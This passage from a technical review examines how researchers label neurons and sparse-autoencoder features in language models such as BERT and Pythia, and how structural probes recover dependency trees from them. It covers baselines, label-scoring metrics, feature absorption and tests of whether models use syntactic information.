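The main example is neuron 221, one of the 768 numbers in BERT's last-layer vectors. On questions from the website Quora, its strongest examples are questions about what a song means. On Wikipedia passages, they are sentences that open with a date, as in "On 15 September 1940". In novels, they describe someone taking an object out of something, such as a document from a briefcase or a business card from a pocket. A researcher who saw only the Wikipedia examples could reasonably have given the neuron a syntactic label, such as "sentences that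 open with a prepositional phrase", but the examples from Quora and the novels don't fit that label.

### The same neuron in four collections of text

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT. The sentences came from Quora, two samples of Wikipedia, and a collection of novels. The researchers represented each sentence by the last-layer vector of the marker token that BERT adds at the start of every input. For each neuron, they took the ten sentences in a dataset that had the highest values for that neuron. They did the same for random directions, ranking sentences by the dot product of the sentence vector with the direction. As a baseline, they drew sets of ten random sentences.

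Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they had been selected by ranking or at random.

| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron's ranking | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top of a random direction's ranking | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
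| Random selection | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The annotators found fewer patterns in randomly selected examples than in the strongest examples, so they were not simply imagining patterns. But they found as many for random directions as for neurons, so a readable list of strongest examples is no evidence that a direction has a special role in the model.

After merging equivalent descriptions, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues don't report how often two collections gave conflicting labels, and that rate can't be calculated from the average because one list can contain two patterns. The samples are also small, with five to eight neuron lists from each collection.

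This is partly because each collection covers a narrow range of English. A linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, using only the sentence's vector. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore lie in a different region of the space in each collection.

That explains why the patterns differ, but not why they appear at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction will contain a cluster of related sentences. What those sentences have in common may have little to do with what the direction tracks elsewhere. To test this, they compared the distances among a list's ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The resulting overlap score, on a scale that runs to 1, was 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists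 without one. The difference is statistically clear, but both scores are very low, so clustering may be only part of the explanation.

Annotators also varied. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

Some directions track the same thing in every collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections, but chance alone would produce almost none. The words with the most trends include *can*, *is*, *are*, *was*, *that* and *if*. Their high frequency makes trends easier to detect, but they are also mostly grammatical words. Someone reading ten sentences would not notice that *is* had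 become slightly more common, so top examples may be least likely to reveal the patterns that generalise best.

The study used whole-sentence vectors, mostly from the last layer, and examined layers 2 and 7 only informally. It therefore doesn't refute the labels that Yun and colleagues gave to learned factors in BERT's token representations. But it does give a reason to be cautious about those labels, because nearly all the examples they printed read like encyclopedia articles.

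### Labels written and scored by a language model

When a language model writes the labels for an SAE's features, a second step usually scores each label by how well it predicts the feature's activations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three ways to do this:

- In simulation, a language model reads the label and predicts the activation on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. This is expensive.
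- In detection, the language model sees whole texts and decides which of them contain a token that activates the feature.
- In fuzzing, the texts have some tokens marked, and the language model decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

Researchers often report results for the last two as an AUROC, the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

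A label can score well and still be a seriously poor match for its feature. Suppose that a collection of a million sentences contains 10,000 clefts, such as "It was the neighbour who called", and that a feature labelled "cleft" is active in 3,000 sentences. Precision is the share of those 3,000 sentences that are clefts, and recall is the share of the 10,000 clefts in which the feature is active.

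| Sentences selected | Clefts among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 strongest | 20 | 100% | 0.2% |
| 200 strongest | 196 | 98% | 2% |
| All 3,000 with any activation | 2,400 | 80% | 24% |

Recall has to be tiny in the first two rows, because 200 sentences can't contain 10,000 clefts. Only the last row is informative, because it shows that the feature is inactive on 7,600 clefts.

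Detection scoring would probably miss it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, score each label on 100 texts that activate the feature and 100 that don't. In the invented collection, fewer than 1% of the inactive sentences are clefts, so a sample of 100 would contain about one. A language model that recognised every cleft would agree with the feature on about 80 of the active sentences and 99 of the inactive ones, giving an accuracy of roughly 90%. To measure recall, the researcher has to start from a list of clefts and count how many activate the feature.

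### Scores for models that have learned nothing

If label scores measure what a model has learned, they should fall sharply when the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting token representations. Some versions kept the trained starting vector for each token, and others randomised those vectors too. In a separate control, every occurrence of a token got a new random starting vector, unrelated to the vectors for its other occurrences.

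A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models.

The control suggests that the randomised models did so well because random weights still turn the same token into a similar vector each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for *which* in a network that has learned no English, and the label "the word *which*" scores highly because it is accurate.

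To separate such features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token $t$. With logarithms to base 2, a feature active only on *which* has an entropy $H$ of 0, and one spread evenly over 16 words has an entropy of 4. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, whereas in randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. So the trained models' features were different, but the average label score did not reflect this. Heap and colleagues state that SAEs may well capture something real in trained models.

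Entropy is a useful first filter for syntactic labels because a feature with very low entropy is probably tracking a particular word, regardless of its grammatical role. High entropy is much weaker evidence that a syntactic label is correct, since the control with inconsistent starting vectors also had high entropy throughout.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, the features' directions were random and fixed while the encoder learned when to activate them. In another, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, except for the activation thresholds. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or above. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these baselines came close to ordinary SAEs. In the paper's summary figures,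 the baselines scored 0.87 on labels, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting known concepts from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's output.

The soft-frozen SAE matched the ordinary one on label scores, but its directions still have plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. This is a large value in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space, where two random directions have a cosine near zero. All the baselines also work on a trained model's representations, which contain real structure. Their good scores are therefore compatible with real patterns in the model, much as BERT's random directions produced readable lists. The scores mainly count against treating a high score as proof that an SAE has found the model's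 own units.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial vectors from 3,200 known factors, with about 20 active at a time, and checked how many an SAE recovered. When the factors differed in frequency, as they do in language, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK design recovered 43% of the factors and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most frequent ones. If real models behave similarly, an SAE is more likely to find a factor for plural nouns than one for clefts, even when the model represents both.

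As of 2026, the usual scores can be used to rule out a bad label, but not to establish that a feature is good. None of these studies tested syntactic labels separately, so it is unclear whether such labels would score better or worse than average.

### Retraining with another seed

Another simple check is to train the SAE again. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth feedforward network in Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set the initial weights.

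Features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with a unique partner in the other and maximizes the average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features were shared, and 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in no other run.

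Training longer increased the overlap, and adding more features reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even though TopK SAEs recovered the most factors in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

Features that recurred in more runs tended to have better label scores, but a good score did not guarantee recurrence. A feature for adverbs of frequency, such as *often*, appeared almost unchanged in both runs, with label scores of 0.94 and 0.99. Another feature, for definite articles and similar words in legal and formal text, scored 0.91 in one run, but its closest match in the other run was labeled as punctuation and short connecting words and scored 0.46.

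A feature that doesn't recur across training runs may still be real, since training can settle on any of several good decompositions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the space, but that its features are not a complete list of what the model uses. A single run can therefore support the claim that the representations contain information about definite articles in legal prose, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model has a unit for them.

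### Feature absorption

A feature can also recur and have a sensible label, yet be inactive on clear instances of its own pattern. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this with spelling, where the right answer is always clear, by looking for features of Gemma-2-2B that indicate a token's first letter. One feature seemed to represent "starts with S" and did so fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most tokens beginning with S, but not on *short*.

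A separate feature for the word *short* was active there instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar as the main feature's to the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, but its activation was about five times as high, so it contributed roughly the same amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed this feature, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell sharply. Removing everything except its "starts with S" component had no significant effect, so the specific feature had absorbed the general one's role.

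The sparsity penalty favors one combined feature over two separate ones. If "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, each present at strength 1, the penalty is 2 for separate features and about 1.41 for a combined one. Since *short* always starts with S, the combined feature represents the word accurately. The general "starts with S" feature can then stay at zero on *short* and still match its label on other words.

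In artificial data with four known factors, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one factor could occur only with another. Absorption also occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested on a language model, and more often in SAEs with more features or fewer active ones. No SAE feature matched the linear probe.

Grammar has many such hierarchies. Every occurrence of *children* is a plural noun, and every occurrence of *was* is a past-tense verb. A plural-noun feature could therefore be inactive on *children*, with a feature for that word carrying the plural information instead. This need not happen for every common plural, but where it did, it would affect interventions on number features, because removing the general feature would leave the plural information for *children* in place. The dictionary that Yun and colleagues learned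 from BERT has the same kind of penalty, so it is probably susceptible to the same problem.

### Grammatical information in negative values

Lists of strongest examples also leave out the lowest values. In a feedforward network, each neuron computes a number, called its pre-activation, and passes it through an activation function. The older ReLU function turns every negative number into zero, so it made sense to look only at high values. Many current models use smoother functions such as SiLU, which turns −1 into about −0.27, a value that later parts of the model can still use.

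In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use negative pre-activations. They selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose pre-activations deviated most from a bell curve. Such neurons tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. Kong and colleagues then set only the negative pre-activations of these neurons to zero.

Any damage to a model may hurt its grammar, so the choice of control matters. One control applied the same change to an equal number of random neurons. The other applied it to the neurons whose distributions were closest to a bell curve, changing enough of them to make the model equally bad at predicting ordinary text. This required changing 40% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, 50% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen3 8B.

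Only changing the selected 1% of neurons caused large drops on BLiMP and on a second set of grammatical minimal pairs. Llama and Mistral dropped more than Qwen. On eight tests of science, reasoning and reading in Llama, changing the matched control neurons raised the error rate by about 11 percentage points, while changing the selected neurons raised it by about 4. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, was the one exception. In Llama, the extra prediction errors were mainly on determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles, with no such excess on nouns, main verbs or adjectives.

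This is good evidence that some of the information these models need for grammar lies in activation values that never appear in a list of top-activating examples. The intervention changed many neurons at once, so the result can't be used to label any single neuron. It also applies most directly to neurons, because SAE features can't have negative activations, although an SAE can use one feature for each end of a direction. For a neuron, the obvious remedy is to read the lowest-activating examples as well as the highest.

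### Inspection as a source of hypotheses

Peng and colleagues accept that SAE features are unreliable but argue that this matters less for discovery, because once researchers have found a concept through a feature, they can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the activations. For example, if a feature leads them to suspect that headlines about protests attract more readers, they can mark which headlines are about protests and count the clicks. A feature that misses half of those headlines is still useful, since researchers only needed it to come up with the hypothesis.

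This argument is persuasive for claims about text, but a claim about a syntactic factor is about the model, so the researcher can't discard the activations. Direct labelling still helps because it gives the researcher a list of constructions to check against the activations. But if the feature is inactive on most of the clefts, the hypothesis that it represents clefts has failed, even if the feature was useful in forming it.

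### Reading a feature from the weights

Another reply is to stop relying on examples. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that a list of contexts shows when a feature is active and leaves open what it changes in the model. They read the second part from the weights:

$$\ell_{\text{in}} = w_{\text{enc}} W_E^{\top}, \qquad \ell_{\text{out}} = \text{Norm}(w_{\text{dec}})\, W_U$$

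Here $w_{\text{enc}}$ and $w_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature's encoder and decoder vectors, $W_E$ contains the starting vectors of all tokens, and $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. The first result measures how strongly each token tends to activate the feature, and the second measures how much the feature promotes each token as the next token. For example, one Gemma-2-9B feature promotes *freezer*, *refrigeration*, *ice* and *chilled*. Neither calculation uses a text corpus, so a narrow corpus can't distort the result.

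Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. When they applied these criteria to the promoted tokens, about 24% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B, averaged over layers. The exact shares depend on the cut-offs, which they set at the median of one layer. They then set semantic features to zero while the model ran. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, this changed the score of the feature's top token more than removing a matched non-semantic feature did. Each test used the text that activated the feature most, so the tests provide little evidence about weaker activations.

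These criteria suit lexical features better than syntactic ones. A feature that predicts a plural verb should promote *are*, *were* and *have*, which are grammatically related but spelled differently, so it could fail the spelling test.

Liu and Deng's second analysis may be more relevant to grammar. They calculated how each feature affects attention in the next layer, either by changing which tokens a token attends to or by making other tokens attend to it more. Removing features with a strong predicted effect typically changed attention at least 43 times as much as removing matched features for the first role, and 9 to 37 times as much for the second. Agreement depends on attention, so some syntactic features could have such a role without promoting any recognisable set of words. The calculation identifies a feature's role but not the grammatical relation behind it.

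### What a sound inspection would include

If a factor's strongest examples suggest relative clauses, a sound inspection would also take examples from several genres and from the whole range of activations, including zero and, if the factor can be negative, its lowest values. The person or language model writing the label would also see lists from random directions and lists of random sentences, without knowing which lists were which.

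Researchers should then test the label on new text in which annotators have marked every relative clause, and report both precision and recall for each genre. They should read the misses as carefully as the hits. If the misses are concentrated on a few common words, absorption is a likely cause, and researchers can check which other features are active on those words. A linear probe can show whether the vector still contains the relative-clause information, provided that control tasks rule out that the probe merely memorised its training words.

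For an SAE feature, the researcher would repeat the whole procedure on a randomised copy of the model and on an SAE trained with a different seed. If the randomised copy yields an equally good relative-clause feature, the label probably depends on words like *who* and *which*. If the second SAE has no matching feature, the researcher should claim only that the representation contains the information, without assigning it to a particular feature.

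The weights can then suggest what the factor does, such as promoting certain verbs or directing attention to the noun before the clause, and later interventions can test that suggestion. All this takes much longer than reading twenty examples, so it is practical only for the few factors that a study's argument depends on.

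## Dependency trees recovered from BERT with a linear probe

Linguists have parsed many thousands of English sentences by hand, so researchers can test for dependency structure directly instead of searching for factors and then naming them. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether BERT's token representations contain whole dependency trees. They trained one linear transformation, used for every sentence, to place two words close together if they are close in the tree. On BERT-large, it recovered 82.5% of the links between words in new sentences. Researchers have since argued about how much of that score reflects syntax and whether BERT uses the trees.

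### Tree distance as vector distance

The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "The dog chased a cat", *the* depends on *dog*, *a* depends on *cat*, and both nouns depend on *chased*. The distances are:

| | the | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **dog** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **chased** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
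| **a** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **cat** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The word pairs at distance 1 are the links of the tree, so the table of distances contains everything about the tree except the type and direction of each link.

Hewitt and Manning looked for a matrix $B$ that reproduces such tables from token representations:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the representations of two words at one layer of BERT. If they have $m$ numbers each, $B$ has $k$ rows and $m$ columns, and it turns each representation into a vector of $k$ numbers. Training adjusts $B$ to minimise

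$$\sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| \, d_T(w_i, w_j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert_2^2 \, \right|$$

where $d_T$ is the true tree distance and $|s_\ell|$ is the length of sentence $\ell$. A sentence of 20 words has 400 entries in its table, and dividing by the squared length stops long sentences from dominating. BERT's own weights stay fixed throughout. The sentences and parses come from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of *Wall Street Journal* text. Where BERT splits a word into several tokens, the probe uses the average of their vectors.

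Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance worked much better than ordinary distance and left the reason open. Geometry provides at least part of the answer. If every link has its own axis, the words of the example can have these coordinates:

$$\text{chased } (0,0,0,0), \quad \text{dog } (1,0,0,0), \quad \text{the } (1,1,0,0), \quad \text{cat } (0,0,1,0), \quad \text{a } (0,0,1,1)$$

The squared distance between *the* and *a* is then 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and all the other squared distances also match the table. The same construction works for any tree. Ordinary distance cannot match the tree once a verb has three dependents. Each dependent would have to be 1 away from the verb and 2 away from the other two dependents, so the verb would have to lie halfway between every pair of them, which is impossible for three different points.

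### Rebuilding the parse

The probe's distances are never exact whole numbers, so the tree has to be rebuilt from approximate ones. The usual method is a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest possible total distance. One way to find it is to link the closest pair first, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. Suppose the probe gives these distances (invented for illustration):

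| Pair | Predicted distance | Link added? |
|---|---|---|
| the–dog | 0.7 | yes |
| a–cat | 0.9 | yes |
| dog–chased | 1.2 | yes |
| chased–cat | 1.4 | yes |
| chased–a | 1.5 | no, it would close a loop |

Five words need four links, so the tree is complete, and all four links are correct even though the distance between *chased* and *cat* is off by 40%. If the probe had put *chased* and *a* at a distance of 1.3, the procedure would have linked those two words and then skipped the link between *chased* and *cat*. The rebuilt tree would then have three of the four true links, for an undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) of 75%. UUAS is the share of true links that appear in the rebuilt tree.

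A rule that links every word to the next one also scores 75% on this sentence, though it uses no grammatical information. The probe's scores therefore mean little unless they are compared with baselines.

Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict a word's depth from the squared length of $Bh_i$. Depth is the number of links between the word and the top of the tree. In the example, *chased* has depth 0, the nouns have depth 1 and the determiners have depth 2. Depth shows the direction of each link, because the deeper of the two linked words is the dependent.

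### Scores and baselines

ELMo, the other model in the study, is an older recurrent network. Three of the baselines use its layer 0, where a word has the same vector in every sentence.

| Representation | Links recovered (UUAS) | Correlation with tree distance | Top word identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo layer 0 | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| ELMo layer 0, averaged over nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% |
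| ELMo layer 0 plus an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% |

The most informative baseline is the untrained recurrent layer. It mixes information between words through random weights, so it has the capacity of ELMo's first layer but has learned no English. The trees recovered from it are mostly chains of neighbouring words with a few simple deviations. BERT-large scores about 23 points higher, and this difference is a better estimate of what BERT has learned than its total score of 82.5%.

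The last column is a weaker test of structure. A probe on ELMo's fixed vectors finds the top word in more than half the sentences, probably because that word is usually a verb and the vectors show which words are verbs.

The best layers are the seventh of 12 in BERT-base and the fifteenth and sixteenth of 24 in BERT-large. This agrees with the middle-layer peak that Graichen and colleagues found across probing studies.

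Hewitt and Manning also varied $k$, the number of dimensions that $B$ keeps. Accuracy stopped improving at about 64 or 128 dimensions in all three models, although BERT-base has 768 per token and BERT-large has 1,024. Hewitt and Manning found this similarity curious. It may partly reflect the task, because an exact fit needs one dimension for each link in the sentence, or 49 for a sentence of 50 words.

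### A shared subspace with arbitrary axes

The probe finds a shared factor in that it uses one subspace for every token of every sentence. *The dog* and *a treaty* have different vectors, but after multiplication by the same $B$, the determiner should be about one unit from its noun in both. Each token has $k$ coordinates in the subspace, with no single activation, like that of an SAE feature, that measures how much syntax the token contains. In the distance probe, only the differences between tokens in the same sentence are meaningful.

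The individual coordinates need not mean anything. If $Q$ is any rotation of the $k$-dimensional space, then

$$\lVert QB(h_i - h_j) \rVert_2^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert_2^2$$

The matrices $QB$ and $B$ therefore give the same distances, loss and trees. In the coordinates for "The dog chased a cat", the first axis represents the link between *dog* and *chased*, but a rotation would spread that link over several axes without changing any distance. The data can determine at most $B^{\top}B$, and the particular axes depend on where training started. Reading the top-activating examples for one row of $B$ would therefore mean interpreting an arbitrary direction, and Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that arbitrary directions also produce lists that look interpretable. The sparse coding that Yun and colleagues applied to BERT doesn't have this problem, because its L1 penalty changes when the factors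 rotate.

The subspace extends beyond English. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes an experiment on multilingual BERT in which the same linear probe reconstructed tree distances in all the languages tested. The fit also depends on the annotation scheme. In a comparison of two schemes, BERT and ELMo matched Universal Dependencies, the most widely used one, better than a more surface-oriented one in most languages.

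### Adding the type and direction of a link

The distance probe gives the same tree for "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" if the distances are right, since both nouns are one link from the verb. The difference between subject and object is lost. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, tried to recover it from the angle of each link. Their polar probe is also a single matrix, but it considers the difference vector $s = h_i - h_j$ for each linked pair and adds a second loss:

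$$\mathcal{L}_A = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s, s'} \Big( \cos(Bs, Bs') - \mathbb{1}[\,t(s) = t(s')\,] \Big)^2$$

The sum is over $N$ pairs of links, and the last term is 1 if the two links have the same type and 0 otherwise. The loss is lowest when all subject links point the same way and are at right angles to object links. To classify a new link, the probe compares its direction with the average direction of each type. Swapping the two words reverses the vector, so the sign of the cosine shows which word is the head. Training minimises the distance loss plus ten times the angular loss.

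No matrix can satisfy both losses perfectly. For example, in *the big red dog*, both adjectives depend on *dog* through the same type of link. If the two links had the same direction and length, *big* and *red* would be mapped to the same point, although their tree distance is 2. Despite this conflict, the polar probe recovers about as many links in practice as the original probe.

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the polar probe on 11,827 sentences of web text and tested it on the sixteenth layer of BERT-large and two causal models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They measured how well the cosine between two links predicts whether the links have the same type. The AUC was 95% for the polar probe, 80% for the raw vectors, 74% for the structural probe and 50%, or chance, for a polar probe on a randomly initialised model. The polar probe recovered the correct type, direction and endpoints for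 70.2% of links in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama and 60.6% in Mistral. In Llama, the probe worked best with 128 dimensions.

Parts of speech account for much of this result, since raw vectors already reach 80%. A determiner link always joins a determiner to a noun, so the difference between their vectors will look similar in every sentence. Subject and object links are a better test because both usually join a noun to a verb, and they point in clearly different directions in the probe's space. The probe also placed the words of "The book fascinates my teacher" in almost the same positions when a long relative clause separated *book* from its verb.

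Unlike the rows of $B$, these directions have names, which Diego-Simón and colleagues supplied through the training labels. They list the lack of an unsupervised version as a limitation.

### Whether the probe learns the task itself

A probe with enough adjustable numbers can learn to parse from any vectors that identify the words. Its accuracy would then reflect its own training more than BERT's. To measure this, Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word a random tag and used it for every occurrence, so *cat* might always be a "preposition" and *chased* always a "determiner". Such tags have no pattern, so the probe can only memorise them. The selectivity of a probe is

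$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

A probe that scores 97% on real tags and 95% on random ones has a selectivity of 2 points, so its 97% is weak evidence about the representations. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective at tagging than small neural networks with similar accuracy. The neural networks predicted dependency links more accurately than the linear probes, and redesigning the networks could make them more selective with a small loss of accuracy.

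This favours the structural probe, which is linear. The baselines support it more directly, since the same kind of probe does far worse on ELMo's fixed vectors and on the untrained recurrent layer, and the polar probe falls to chance on a random model. By contrast, Heap and colleagues found that SAE labels scored well on randomised models.

Selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that uses prompts scored 74.48% on a tagging control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This made it the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that token representations contain nothing that helps predict random tags. A vector that identifies the word does help, because the tags depend only on the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description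 Length* (2020) avoids the comparison by measuring the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the representations, which accounts for effort as well as accuracy.

### Nonsense words and the role of vocabulary

A probe could use associations between words to guess a sentence's structure, just as someone who knew the words *dog*, *chased* and *cat* but no grammar could guess that the dog is likely to do the chasing. Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell tested this in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which put invented words in grammatical positions. An invented example is "The florp wibbed a dax", which has the same parse as "The dog chased a cat". They trained two probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on the nonsense ones. One was the structural probe, and the other was a related probe that learns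 the same kind of distance but is trained only to get the final tree right. Both did worse on the nonsense sentences, though in most cases they still beat the baselines.

The drop shows that the scores on ordinary text depend partly on vocabulary. It could come from the probe or from BERT itself, because BERT has to split *florp* into unfamiliar fragments and may build a worse representation of the whole sentence.

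Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, addressed the question with real words. They measured each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it in context, and found that it had little effect on whether the probe recovered a link. If the probe relied mainly on familiar combinations, links to surprising words should have been much harder to recover. But the model still learned those words in training, so this result only partly answers the nonsense test.

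A more recent result supports the critics. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, calculated the probe's score separately for 42 types of link and asked why the scores differ. One of their explanations is the variety of head words, measured by

$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 \sum_y Z_{xy}\, p(y)$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of links whose head is the word $x$, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity of two words on a scale from 0 to 1. For two equally common heads, $H$ is 1 bit if they are unrelated, 0.42 if their similarity is 0.5, and 0 if they are interchangeable. Each extra bit lowered the share of recovered links by about 8 percentage points, after accounting for how far apart the linked words are. The variety of dependents had no comparable effect.

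A rule that applied to any verb and its subject would work equally well for varied and uniform heads. Vigneaux and colleagues therefore see a measurable limit on how abstract the models' syntax is. Vocabulary doesn't fully explain their results, though, because none of them held for a model pre-trained on sentences with shuffled words, which preserve information about which words occur together.

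### Whether the model uses the trees

Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing a property from the representations and measuring how much the model's word predictions change. One way to remove a property is to train a linear probe for it, delete the direction the probe uses from every vector, and repeat until no linear probe can find the property. If the predictions hardly change, the model made little use of it. They removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's representations and found that how well a probe recovered a property was not correlated with how much BERT's predictions depended on it. A high UUAS therefore doesn't show that BERT relies on tree distances.

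Deleting 64 dimensions is an imprecise way to test whether a model uses a tree, since it may destroy much more than syntax. Mycal Tucker and colleagues instead edited the representations so that the probe would find a different parse. For example, "The coach knew the captain and the keeper ___ tired" has two parses. The verb should be *was* if *the keeper* begins a new clause, and *were* if the coach knew something about both players. The researcher adjusts the token vectors until the probe's distances match one of the parses, runs the rest of the model, and checks whether the probability of *were* changes in the expected direction. Tucker and colleagues found such effects in some BERT-based models, which is evidence that these models use something like the probe's tree distances.

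If an edit has no effect, the probe may have learned to read a redundant copy of the information that the model doesn't use. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by randomly hiding parts of the vectors while training the probe, so that it had to use all the copies. Edits guided by these probes revealed effects that earlier edits had missed. The third objection can therefore be answered for some models and sentence types, but each case requires an intervention, because the probe's score doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

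*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), which Manning co-authored, trained three syntactic probes on 32 open models and found that probe accuracy did not clearly predict the models' accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs. Each model might still use its trees, because the models may represent dependency links about equally well and differ in what else they know. BLiMP also tests quantifiers and where words such as *ever* are allowed, which tree distances alone don't determine.

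### Structural probes on newer models

The basic result also holds for newer causal models. In 2025, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes on Llama 2 and Mistral recovered links more accurately than the raw vectors did, and far more accurately than a baseline that uses only word distance. But BERT-large had scored higher than both models on the same web text in the polar probe study, with about a twentieth of their parameters.

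The likely reason is that a causal model's vector for an opening *The* can't contain anything about the noun it depends on, because that noun comes later.

The probes also have a strong bias towards nearby words. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points when three words separated the subject and verb, as in "The cat quickly and silently walks". For links very deep in the tree, the probe did no better than the raw vectors. Even in *the keys to the cabinet are*, the probe tends to link the verb to *cabinet* as well as *keys*. BERT-large is less affected. In his blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt had shown that subjects and verbs stayed close in BERT-large as more nouns came between them, but he used only a few sentences and noted that the trees contained other errors.

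On such sentences, the probe misses the subject more often when the nearby noun matches it in number, as in *the key to the cabinet is*, than when the two differ. Yet earlier studies had found that a matching noun makes models more confident of the correct verb form. This contrast suggests that the model doesn't predict the verb from the probe's tree alone. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probe may make these errors because most links in its training data join adjacent words, because the model encodes syntax in a curved space that a linear probe distorts, or because the model represents some links badly.

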